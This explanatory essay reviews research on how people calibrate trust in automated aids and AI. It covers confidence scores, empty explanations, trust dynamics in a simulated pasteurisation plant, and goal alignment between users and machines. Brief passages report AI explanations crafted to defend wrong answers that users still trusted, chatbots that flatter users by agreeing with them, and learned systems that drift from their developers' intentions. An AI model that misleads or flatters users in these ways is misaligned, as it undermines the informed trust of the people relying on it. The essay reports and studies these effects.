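The gain depends on how often the pharmacist is right on the cases that are hard for the program. If the pharmacist gets a share *h* of those right, the total is 475 + 500*h*, which is better than always following the program as long as *h* is above 45%. Cases that are hard for the program may be hard for people too. If *h* is only 50%, the total falls to 725, and the label adds 25 correct doses instead of 100.

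If the display always showed "high", the program would still be right 70% of the time, but a "high" label would now mean a 70% chance of being right instead of 95%. A pharmacist who kept following "high" recommendations would accept all 1,000 and get 700 right, 100 fewer than before. Wrong recommendations accepted would rise from 25 to 300. Knowing that the program is right 70% of the time overall would not recover the loss, because the pharmacist could no longer tell which recommendations to question.

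A display that always showed "70%" would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones, even if the machine were right 70% of the time. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) distinguishes whether confidence matches accuracy from whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which researchers call sensitivity. A machine that reports 100% whenever it is right and 99% whenever it is wrong is overconfident, but a user who knew the pattern could sort its answers perfectly.

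Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derive the general rule behind the example, that people should follow the machine when its chance of being right on this case, given its stated confidence, is higher than their own. To test how much people gain in practice, they had 110 participants judge which colour was most common among moving dots. Participants then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time.

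Four versions of the AI were each right 66% of the time and differed only in sensitivity, which is how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People's final accuracy was 67% when confidence had no connection with correctness, and it rose to 69%, 73% and 78% as sensitivity increased. A fifth version was right only 55% of the time but had nearly perfect sensitivity, and people who used it also reached 78%. It therefore helped people more than the more accurate versions whose confidence was less informative.

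People could still have done better. They would have reached about 84% if they had followed the best of the 66% versions only when it was right and done as well as usual on the rest.

### Confidence scores that mislead

Those participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn what the scores meant. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens without that feedback. People had to identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

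After ten practice photographs, only 28.6% of the group with the underconfident AI recognised that its confidence scores were too low, and only 26.2% of the group with the overconfident AI recognised that its scores were too high. Trust reported on questionnaires did not differ significantly between the groups, but people adopted the overconfident AI's advice 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the AI whose scores were accurate on average and 40% for the underconfident one. Accurate scores improved people's answers most, by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for overconfident scores and 6.5 for underconfident ones.

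In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, and gave them the correct answers during practice. About three-quarters of those whose AI was overconfident or underconfident now described it correctly. The rest did not, even though they had ticked a box to say they understood the statement. But doubting the AI's confidence scores also made people lose trust in its accuracy, which had not changed, and those with the overconfident version rejected more of its correct advice. Their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

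Longer practice with results after every case seems to work better. Li and Steyvers (2026, *Learning to Trust*) showed 200 people an AI's confidence and asked them only whether its answer was right. Over fifty trials, people with an overconfident AI improved from 55% correct in the first ten to 87% in the last ten. Those with an underconfident AI improved from 62% to 88%, and those with ordinary confidence scores from 62% to 86%.

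The researchers describe this learning with an equation that converts the stated confidence *c* into the accuracy *v* that the person expects:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Their estimated starting values were about 0.60 and 0.69, so the average person treated a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 10% as nearly 29%. After each result, both values shift in proportion to the gap between the outcome and what the person expected. An overconfident AI causes more disappointments, which lower *b*.

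One group had an AI that gave low confidence scores when it was right and high scores when it was wrong. Accuracy in this group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of people never learned the pattern, compared with under 15% in the other groups. Those who failed had worked out that they couldn't rely on the scores, but not that they could read them in reverse. They had mostly stopped responding to the scores, and their average *w* was close to zero.

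These conditions favored learning because the scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped, the task only required reading them, and the result appeared at once. A pharmacist, by contrast, may never learn whether a particular warning was justified. People also need a fair idea of their own ability before they can tell when a machine is more likely to be right than they are. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that when the person's confidence and the AI's are both mistaken, it becomes extremely hard to reach a correct final decision.

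### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can be as uninformative as a label that always shows "high". Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but adds no information, such as "we recommend this dose because it is the most suitable one". Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, trace the idea to research from the 1970s in which people accepted empty excuses for small inconveniences. They also describe a study of an app that recommended healthy choices, in which an empty explanation raised reported trust as much as a real one.

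Their own experiment asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US state pension. During practice, one group received explanations that reflected how the calculation worked, another received explanations with no new information, and a third received none. Everyone then took a test without help. People rated the real and empty explanations as equally satisfying, but those given real ones made smaller errors on the test than those given empty ones, and earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups. Empty explanations gave no significant benefit over none at all. The ratings measured satisfaction rather than trust, but the results show that people's opinion of an explanation can be a poor guide to what they learned from it.

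Explanations do not always increase trust, however. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found higher trust ratings with every format it tested, but *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that no explanation, real or random, increased trust. In the 2019 experiment, explanations lowered trust in the most accurate classifier, and no explanation led people to trust one that was nearly always wrong. The participants had labelled the same items themselves, so they could compare the classifier's answers with their own and had less need to rely on the explanations.

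People who cannot check the answer are easier to mislead. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people who based their trust on the AI's explanation trusted it almost equally whether the explanation was honest or written to defend a wrong answer.

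## How trust follows demonstrated reliability

People who cannot check a machine's explanation may still be able to judge the machine by its record. Demonstrated reliability is the share of correct outcomes a user has seen a system produce, not an accuracy figure printed on it. Much of what researchers know about its effect on trust comes from experiments by Neville Moray, Bonnie Muir and John Lee, who used a computer simulation of a small pasteurisation plant. The simulation suited this research because participants could see how well the plant was running and switch off the automation whenever they preferred to do the work themselves.

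### The pasteurisation plant

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. They had to match the flow to the heat, because pasteurisation must heat a liquid enough to kill harmful microbes without spoiling it. The plant processed imaginary orange juice, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. The researchers measured performance as the plant's output divided by its input.

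Sometimes a pump delivered a different flow from the one the operator had set. *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) lists faults of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. With a 35% fault, a pump set to 14 units might deliver 9.1 or 18.9. These percentages are averages. Moray told Raeth and Reising that each fault combined a constant error with random variation, so the flow operators saw kept changing.

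Trust fell after faults and rose again once they stopped, but neither change happened all at once. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports that both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. When a fault continued, trust declined until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) adds that trust could then begin to recover while the fault continued, but it did not return to its earlier level.

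Lee and See suggest one reason why trust did not fully recover. Operators could see the automatic pump controller work only while it was switched on, so those who had changed to manual control had no new evidence that it was working properly again. In some later studies of automated cars that Jieun Lee cites, trust did recover fully. In one of them, by Kraus and colleagues (2019), trust dipped just after the car asked the driver to take over, then continued to rise as the car drove without errors. Trust may have recovered more fully in those drivers than in the plant's operators because the drivers saw the automation succeed afterwards.

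In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray report two experiments with a similar plant. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This reaction may be reasonable, since an operator who sees a pump waver harmlessly has some reason to worry about how it will behave later.

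Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation they trusted and did the rest of the work by hand. With a few notable exceptions, trust changed very little with experience.

They also expected the basis of trust to change over time, from predictability (the machine behaves consistently) to dependability, and finally to faith that it would cope with situations the operator had not yet seen. They found the reverse, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at the start. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with a newly programmed plant and 12 male students, and then again with engineering students. Both times, dependability best predicted trust at the start, so it is doubtful that people generally begin with faith and turn to the evidence later.

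### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray used their participants' ratings to fit an equation that estimates trust on one trial from what happened on that trial and the one before. Raeth and Reising give it with its fitted numbers:

trust(*t*) = 0.570 × trust(*t* − 1) + 0.062 × performance(*t*) − 0.062 × 0.210 × performance(*t* − 1) − 0.740 × fault(*t*) + 0.740 × 0.400 × fault(*t* − 1)

Here *t* is the current trial and *t* − 1 the previous one. Trust is the rating from 1 to 10, and performance is a percentage from 0 to 100. Fault is a code for fault size, with 0 for none and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also include a random disturbance term for everything the other terms leave out.

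The number 0.570 means that a little over half of one trial's trust carries over to the next. The terms for the previous trial's performance and faults reduce how much of their effect remains. If a pump has a 35% fault for a single trial and the plant's performance stays the same, trust falls by 0.740 × 4, or 2.96 points. It is still 0.50 points below where it would have been on the next trial, and 0.29 below on the one after that. If the fault also cuts performance by 10 percentage points, the first drop is 3.58 points. The separate fault term fits Muir and Moray's finding that people lose trust in a machine that shows signs of incompetence, even when it does no damage.

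If a fault never ends and performance stays constant, the equation lowers trust by 2.96 points on the first trial. The loss grows over the following trials until it levels off at about 4.1 points. Trust can then recover only through better performance. This is a plausible description of an operator who learns to compensate for a bad pump, but the equation has no term for understanding the fault, so it predicts the same trust for an operator who understands it and one who finds the right settings by luck.

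The equation also implies that first impressions fade quickly. If two operators' trust ratings start four points apart and they then see identical trials, the gap shrinks to 57% of its previous size with each trial and is about a quarter of a point after five. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding trials from further back did not improve the fit. But the participants rated their trust after every trial and could see the plant's output. People who see less of the results may keep their first impressions longer.

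Outside the conditions of the experiment, the equation can give impossible values. With perfect performance and no faults, trust would settle at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model does not explain why trust should be a simple weighted sum, and that it may apply only to that experiment. The model also uses the same weight for a rise in performance as for a fall. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites several studies in which failures changed trust much more than successes did. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between sets of weights, so that good and bad performance can affect trust by different amounts.

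### From trust to reliance

Lee and Moray's 1994 model predicts how much operators use the automation, rather than how much they say they trust it. Lee and See report that it accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. John Lee's dissertation gives the range as 60.9% to 86.5%, for a model that combines trust, confidence in one's own manual control and individual biases towards manual or automatic operation. People sometimes wrongly attribute this figure to the 1992 equation.

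Self-confidence affects reliance because operators choose between using the automation and doing the job themselves. Someone who rates their trust in the automatic pump 7 out of 10 and their confidence in their own skill 9 may run it by hand. Someone who rates the pump 5 and their own skill 3 may leave it on automatic, relying on it more than the first person does despite trusting it less. Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well, where they were more confident of finding their own way.

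The high percentage is good evidence that these attitudes and habits together can predict reliance in the plant, but it does not measure the contribution of trust alone. An operator who always prefers manual control is easy to predict even if we know nothing about their trust. John Lee also reports in his dissertation that the operators' individual biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation, so part of what the model explained was in place before they had seen the pumps succeed or fail.

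### When a small fault does more harm than a large one

Whether a user can predict an error sometimes matters more than its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large, constant one. They cite Muir and Moray's plant study and later work by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000).

Suppose an operator needs a flow of 100 litres a minute. One pump always delivers 35% less than its setting, so the operator sets it to 154 and gets almost exactly 100. Another pump is off by up to 15% in either direction, and the error changes from minute to minute. At a setting of 100 it may deliver anything from 85 to 115, and changing the setting can't correct for this. The pump with the larger error is therefore more useful, as long as the error stays constant and the operator knows about it.

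A pharmacist can do something similar with a prescription checker. If the program always misses dangerous combinations that involve one blood thinner, the pharmacist can check prescriptions for that drug by hand and trust the program with the rest. If it misses the same number of combinations at random, the pharmacist must check every prescription by hand or accept the risk. Lee and See cite research by Riley (1994) in which people relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance.

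The two programs would have the same percentage of correct answers, so a user cannot judge from a reliability figure alone how much trust either one deserves. Lee and See note that operators can also lose trust in automation that performs well if it does not behave as they expect.

Jieun Lee's repeated plant experiments give reason for some caution, because both the occurrence and the type of fault had relatively small effects on trust. Users seemed to care more about whether a failure created a serious risk than about its type. Predictability may matter most when people have the time and skill to work out a correction, which will not be true of every user or machine.

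### Why reliability thresholds disagree

Lee and See report some evidence that trust declines quite rapidly when a machine's reliability falls below a certain level, but the studies they cite put that level at 90% (Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, 2000), 70% (Kantowitz and colleagues, 1997) and 60% (Fox, 1996). They conclude that no single figure applies in every case, because trust depends on when failures happen, what their consequences are and what the user expected.

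Part of the disagreement may come from what a user can do instead. Suppose that someone working by hand gets a share *h* of cases right, the machine gets a share *r* right, and the effort of working by hand is worth a fraction *e* of the cost of one error. Relying on the machine pays when

*r* > *h* − *e*

Suppose a person doing a task by hand gets it right 95% of the time. If doing the task by hand costs only 5% as much as an error, as it might in a chemical plant, the machine must be right more than 90% of the time to be worth using. If errors are less expensive, so that the manual work costs 25% as much as one, the threshold falls to 70%, and at 35% it falls to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they produce all three published thresholds without changing the person's skill or how trusting they are.

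The formula describes when using a machine makes sense, while the published estimates concern how people's trust responds. Trust may still roughly follow the same considerations. Kantowitz and colleagues studied drivers who received imperfect traffic information, and a driver who follows a wrong tip usually loses only a few minutes.

Percentages from different tasks are also hard to compare. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so an aid that is right 60% of the time is barely better than chance, but the same score would be impressive with twenty possible answers. Tasks also differ in how often the machine makes a decision, so one that errs once in ten decisions will fail several times a minute in one job and once a week in another.

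A sharp drop in trust may also come partly from the operator's own behaviour. Operators who distrust the automation enough to switch to manual control stop seeing it succeed. Lee and See point out that two people who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up with very different ones, because one leaves the automation on and gains trust while the other works by hand and loses it. Researchers who measured both people's trust after an hour might see what looks like a threshold in reliability, even though both people used the same machine.

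### Machines that get better or worse

Many systems change after people start using them, and the order in which users see good and bad performance can affect their trust. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) asked 98 people whether pictures made of small squares contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the proportions were 51 to 49 and each picture appeared for only 1.2 seconds. An automated aid recommended an answer before each picture.

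The experiment had six blocks of 50 pictures. For one group, the aid's reliability rose in steps of ten percentage points from 50% to 100%, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants knew the aid's accuracy might vary, but nobody told them how. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten pictures.

In the group whose aid was perfect at first and then got worse, trust started high and then fell, lagging behind the aid's decline. But trust also fell steadily in the group whose aid was improving. By the end, that group's aid was always right, yet they trusted it less than they had when it was no better than guessing.

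In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid whose reliability rose from 70% to 100% by the fourth block and then stayed there. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that designers should release automation only when it is reasonably reliable, because trust is hard to regain after a poor start. Lee and See describe a similar result from an earlier study by Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998), in which low initial reliability led to lower trust and reliance even after reliability had improved.

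The participants received no feedback about whether they or the aid had been right, which may explain part of this. They could judge the aid only by comparing its advice with what they thought they saw. Suppose someone judges each picture independently of the aid and is right 70% of the time. An aid that guesses will agree with this person on 50% of the pictures. A perfect aid will agree on only 70%, so it will seem wrong on the other 30%. For someone who is right 90% of the time, agreement would rise from 50% with the guessing aid to 90% with the perfect one, which is a much easier difference to notice. The study also found that the aid's reliability influenced trust more when participants were more confident in themselves, which fits this explanation, although confident people are not always accurate.

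Difficulty noticing the aid's improvement cannot explain why trust rose in one group with an improving aid and fell in the other. For a person who is right 70% of the time, agreement with the aid would rise from 50% to 70% in the first experiment and from 58% to 70% in the second, so the group that lost trust had the larger improvement to notice. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that people who began with the 50% aid may have learned to disregard it. But their accuracy improved as the aid did, so they must have followed it at least some of the time. They may have kept using its advice despite a low opinion they had formed early.

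The comparison between the two improving groups is also limited because Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the second group later instead of assigning people to the groups at random. In the first block, people with the 70% aid reported less trust than those with the 50% aid, so their trust had more room to rise, and a good first impression cannot explain the rise. The safer conclusion is that improving a machine does not guarantee that its users will trust it more.

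### Does experience correct first impressions?

A tidy screen or a pleasant voice might affect users' trust only at the start, until they learn how often the machine is right. For this to happen, they must keep using the system, see its outcomes and be able to tell right ones from wrong ones. They must also judge those outcomes without being swayed by appearance, and later use the system in the same conditions in which they learned about it.

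*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* presents a simple model of trust when all of these conditions hold. It represents trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. The distribution is set by two numbers, which we can think of as the successes and failures a person believes they have seen. The expected reliability is the number of successes divided by the total.

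Suppose two prescription checkers are each right 70% of the time. The polished one impresses its user enough that they start with Beta(9,1), as if it had already been right nine times out of ten. The plain one's user starts with Beta(5,5). Each user then adds the successes and failures they see. After ten typical trials, with seven successes, the estimate for the polished checker is (9 + 7) / (10 + 10), or 0.80. The last column of the table is for a user of the polished checker who notices only half of its errors and counts the rest as successes.

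| Trials | Polished | Plain | Polished, half the errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

With full information, the gap between the polished and plain checkers after *n* trials is 4 / (10 + *n*). It halves in the first ten trials and is under 0.04 after a hundred. The numbers are invented, and a person with a firmer first impression would take longer to change it. Still, the model supports the argument that experience can correct a false impression if the user receives the evidence and counts it properly.

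Even then, two users can come to agree on a wrong estimate. Failures usually affect trust more than successes do, so suppose each user counts every error twice. After 100 trials, the estimates are 0.56 for the polished checker and 0.54 for the plain one. Appearance now has little effect, but both users trust the program too little, since it is right 70% of the time.

**Users may stop too soon.** A pharmacist who gets 65% of difficult prescriptions right alone has no reason to try the plain checker if it seems to be right only 50% of the time. Without trying it, the pharmacist keeps that estimate and never finds out that the program would do better. The polished checker's user starts with far too much trust, but tries the program and ends up with an estimate of 72%. Experience therefore corrects overtrust better than distrust, because people get experience mainly with the machines they are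 willing to use. Lee and See make the same point about the pasteurisation plant, where operators usually had to rely on the automation before their trust in it could grow.

People who trust a machine may not watch it closely enough to learn from its mistakes. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and in John Lee's fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they distrusted. Lee and See warn that when people monitor less, trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. A user could come to miss half the errors this way, as in the last column of the table. Their estimate would then move towards 0.85, and more trials would not correct it.

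Lee and See describe experiments in which people who had several tasks often missed failures of highly reliable automation, whereas people whose only task was to monitor it detected almost all of them. The same happened with experienced pilots and when faults were rare. In one simulated flight, giving the monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures. Moray (2003) has argued that looking less often at a machine that seldom fails can be a sensible use of time. That may be true, but people who look less often also take longer to notice that the machine has got worse.

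However, people with a general tendency to trust are not necessarily inattentive. In a study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of failures when reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

Users cannot learn how reliable an aid is from answers they have no way to judge. Participants in the experiment with coloured squares saw all 300 of the aid's recommendations but never learned which were correct. Pharmacists can have the same difficulty with warnings, because a patient who avoids a dangerous drug combination looks much like a patient who was never at risk. People also ask chatbots many questions whose answers they cannot check.

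Appearance can also affect how people count the outcomes they do see. In some experiments, people judge attractive agents to be more accurate than others with the same record. The drivers in Waytz and colleagues' simulator blamed the car less for the crash when it had a name and a voice. If users count half of a polished program's errors as successes, perhaps because they blame the data or themselves, the model's estimate is 0.85, the same as when they don't notice those errors. Their experience then helps to preserve their first impression.

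A machine's record in one situation may be a poor guide to how it will perform in another. A robot that gets lost in an office may also be unreliable in a fire, but people may follow it anyway. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a room, making obvious navigation errors on the way for half of them. Minutes later, a fire alarm sounded, artificial smoke filled the corridor, and the robot pointed towards a different exit from the one the participants had come in by. All 26 followed its directions. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

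The participants in the experiment may have taken the robot's earlier failure into account and still decided to follow it. In the Beta model, one failure lowers an initial estimate of 0.90 only to 0.82, so a person who began with high trust could reasonably still expect the robot to be right. Others may have thought that a robot designed for emergencies would work better in one than when leading them to a room, or guessed that the researchers would not put them in danger. But the people who had watched the robot get lost followed it just as often as those who had not. In real fires, few users will have seen how a machine performs in a fire before they need its help to escape.

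## Goal alignment between the user and the automation

A machine's record shows how often it succeeds, but by a standard of success that the user may not share. Suppose a hospital sets its prescription checker to suggest the cheapest safe drug for each patient. The program may find that drug every time, yet a pharmacist who cares more about side effects than price would choose a different one for many patients.

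The checker is perfectly reliable, but its goal alignment (the match between what it is built to achieve and what its user wants) is poor. Another program might be designed for exactly what the pharmacist wants and still misread half the kidney results, which would make it well aligned but unreliable.

A polite program can still be poorly aligned with its user. For example, it can apologise for interrupting and still recommend the cheapest drug when the user has other priorities. Designers who want to help patients may also build a poorly aligned product if they wrongly assume that patients care most about price. A firm that cares only about profit may build a well-aligned one because pharmacists buy what suits them. *AI loyalty* (2020) argues for assistants that explicitly put their user's interests first, both as a marketing advantage and as a way to resolve conflicts of interest with developers.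 It also predicts that people will share information more freely with an assistant they trust, which gives a less scrupulous firm a reason to make its assistant seem loyal.

### Designers' intentions and the machine's supposed intentions

Lee and See tie purpose to the designer's intent because a machine has no motives of its own, and an operator can learn that intent from the engineer or the manual. People who attribute intentions to the machine itself may never look for it. A driver who thinks a navigation aid wants to get them home safely may expect it to allow for ice on the road, even though nobody designed it to. The driver may also judge its goals by its tone of voice, as they would a passenger's, rather than by its settings. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research in which people attributed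 human qualities to systems even after researchers told them that the interface was distinct from the machine. A notice that "this is only a program" may therefore do little to stop people from attributing such qualities to it.

The designer's intent has also become a less certain guide to what a machine will do. Many AI systems learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) point out that these systems can depart from their developers' intentions as well as their users' goals. A developer could describe a system's purpose truthfully and still give users the wrong idea of how it behaves.

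### A planner that never makes a mistake

Suppose a driver can take two routes to work. Route A saves 10 minutes and has a risk of 6 on some scale, while route B saves 4 minutes and has a risk of 1. A route planner scores each route as minutes saved minus 0.5 times the risk. The driver is more cautious and would subtract 1.5 times the risk.

| Route | Minutes saved | Risk | Planner's score | Driver's score |
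|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The planner recommends route A. An engineer testing it would record a success, because its figures for time and risk are correct and it has applied its rule properly, but A is the wrong route for this driver.

Making the planner more reliable would make things worse for the driver. If a fault caused it to pick the lower-scoring route on one trip in ten, the driver would get the route they prefer on those trips. Repairing the fault would mean they never get that route.

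If *w* is the number of points someone subtracts for each unit of risk, route A beats route B by 6 − 5*w* points, so they prefer A when *w* is below 1.2 and B when it is above. A driver with a weight of 1 is twice as averse to risk as the planner but would still choose A, by 4 points to 3, so the difference in priorities has no effect on this trip. A long run of satisfactory recommendations may mean only that the planner's and the user's different priorities have not yet led to different choices.

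Drivers may also mistake misalignment for factual error. Someone sent along route A might think the planner had underestimated the risk. Watching more trips would not necessarily correct this, because a planner with the driver's own weight of 1.5, but with a faulty map that showed every risk at a third of its true size, would make the same recommendations.

### Do shared goals increase trust?

People tend to trust a system more when they are told it shares their goals. In an experiment published in 2012, Verberne, Ham and Midden asked people to rank energy efficiency, speed, comfort and safety by how much they mattered when driving. Participants then read about an adaptive cruise control system, which adjusts a car's speed automatically. The system's ranking was either the same as theirs or the reverse, and they trusted it more when it was the same. But for participants who ranked safety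 first, the reversed ranking put safety last, so they may have distrusted the system simply because it sounded dangerous.

The same team's follow-up, *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, left safety out and had 61 people rank the other three goals. They rated the systems' trustworthiness 4.40 out of 7 on average when the goals matched and 3.95 when they were reversed. The difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about .07. Acceptability ratings differed more clearly, at 0.58 for shared goals and −0.10 for reversed ones on a scale from −2 to 2.

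Trust depended more on what the system did, and whether it kept the driver informed, than on its goals. Participants rated their trust at 4.78 for a system that only advised the driver, 4.10 for one that took over accelerating and braking and explained what it was doing, and 3.65 for one that took over without explanation. They judged descriptions of these systems and did not drive with them. The descriptions gave both the participant's ranking and the system's, so participants did not have to work out whether the goals matched. A match that drivers had to discover for themselves might have less effect.

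Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, conveyed AI agents' values through their advice. They gave 89 people a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and achievement, and then a scenario in which they had to rescue a hostage with help from five agents. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended armour, but each added suggestions that expressed a different pair of values, from the participant's top two to their bottom two.

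Contrary to the design, participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first. The researchers suspect that some values people ranked highly in general, such as self-direction, were much less relevant to a hostage rescue than security was. They therefore set aside the intended order and measured the correlation between how similar each participant found an agent and how much they trusted it, which was 0.46. When choosing an agent to take into the building, more than 72% of participants picked the one they had rated highest on similarity and trust.

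This correlation doesn't show that similarity caused the trust. Participants rated both just after reading an agent's message, so those who liked the advice may have rated both highly. But the failed design does suggest that a machine can match someone's general values and still miss what they want in a particular situation.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separates agreement about what to do from agreement about why. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that fitted the participant's measured values and used those values to argue for it. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite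 option.

When choosing which adviser to ask, participants 40% of the time picked the one that shared only their reasons, about ten percentage points more often than the one that shared only their decision and eight points more often than the one that shared both. When they considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the adviser that shared both, although no adviser was a consistent favourite. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time for consultation, but 38% of the time for letting the AI act on their behalf.

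People may welcome a different conclusion from an adviser who understands them, as long as they make the final decision. However, the "opposite" option was only the one that participants' questionnaire scores counted against. Park and colleagues did not assume that participants would reject it, and given the hostage experiment, it seems quite possible that some preferred it.

A system can also seem more capable because it agrees with its user. Participants in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) rated language models that shared their opinions as more competent and more trustworthy, which may help explain the appeal of chatbots that flatter people. Anyone who thinks their opinions are correct will count agreement as a sign of competence. This makes it hard to compare the effects of alignment and reliability using questionnaires, since changing one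 can alter how people judge the other.

In *How does value similarity affect human reliance* (2023), people made ethical decisions with recommendations from an AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to change their decision if its values resembled theirs. However, the AI with dissimilar values had a larger effect on decisions overall.

A likely explanation is that the dissimilar AI disagreed with people more often. In a hypothetical case, if it disagreed on 50 out of 100 decisions and people gave way on 20% of those, it would change ten decisions. If the similar AI disagreed on only ten and people gave way on 40% of those, it would change four. Someone who only counted changed decisions could conclude that people relied more on the AI whose values they didn't share.

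### A robot that learns its partner's priorities

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bhat, Shi, Lyons and Yang tested whether a robot gains trust by adopting its partner's priorities. Participants guided a simulated soldier through 40 sites where gunmen might be hiding. At each site, a robot recommended whether to send in a separate armoured robot for protection. Sending it in took about 15 seconds, but meeting a gunman without protection reduced the soldier's health by 5 points. The better choice depended on how the participant weighed health against time.

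Each participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the recommending robot. The "non-learner" assumed that the participant shared its fixed priorities. The "non-adaptive learner" estimated the participant's priorities from their choices and used the estimate to predict what they would do, but still based its advice on its own priorities. The "adaptive learner" based its advice on the estimate. Nobody told participants which version they had.

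The estimate relies on a model of how people respond to advice. If *t* is the person's trust, from 0 to 1, and *q* is the chance that they would choose the recommended action without being influenced by the advice, then

chance of following the recommendation = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *q*

After each choice, the robot's estimate shifts towards the priorities that make that choice more likely. In this model, the users who trust a misaligned robot most are the slowest to correct it, because they usually follow its recommendations whatever their priorities. Suppose trust is 0.8. A person whose priorities favour the recommended action (*q* = 0.9) follows it 98% of the time, and one whose priorities are against it (*q* = 0.1) still follows it 82% of the time, so the robot learns little when someone agrees. It learns more from a refusal, which is nine times as likely from the second person, but people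 with this much trust seldom refuse.

In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robot began with a good estimate of people's priorities, which the researchers had calculated from earlier participants. In the second, with 24 students, it began with no information about what people tend to prefer.

| Measure | Good estimate: non-learner | Good estimate: adaptive | No information: non-learner | No information: adaptive |
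|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

In the second experiment, trust, agreement and intention to rely on the robot all rose when it adopted its partner's priorities, but team performance did not improve significantly. The performance score combined remaining health and time, weighted by each participant's stated preferences, so a mismatch between the score and participants' goals can't easily explain the lack of improvement. Participants still felt that they had performed better with the adaptive robot, and they were less frustrated.

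In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a companion chapter on the second experiment, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) suggest that participants could usually decide for themselves from the threat level on the screen. They acted in much the same way whichever robot they had, but only the adaptive one learned to recommend what they were already inclined to do. The rise from 28 to 36 recommendations followed would then be due mostly to a change in the robot's advice, and only partly, if at all, to people deferring to it more.

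Adapting brought no benefit in the first experiment, probably because the robot's priorities already suited most participants. They reported less intention to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that did not learn. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive robot's small adjustments made it harder to predict, but with so many measures, the one significant difference could also be due to chance.

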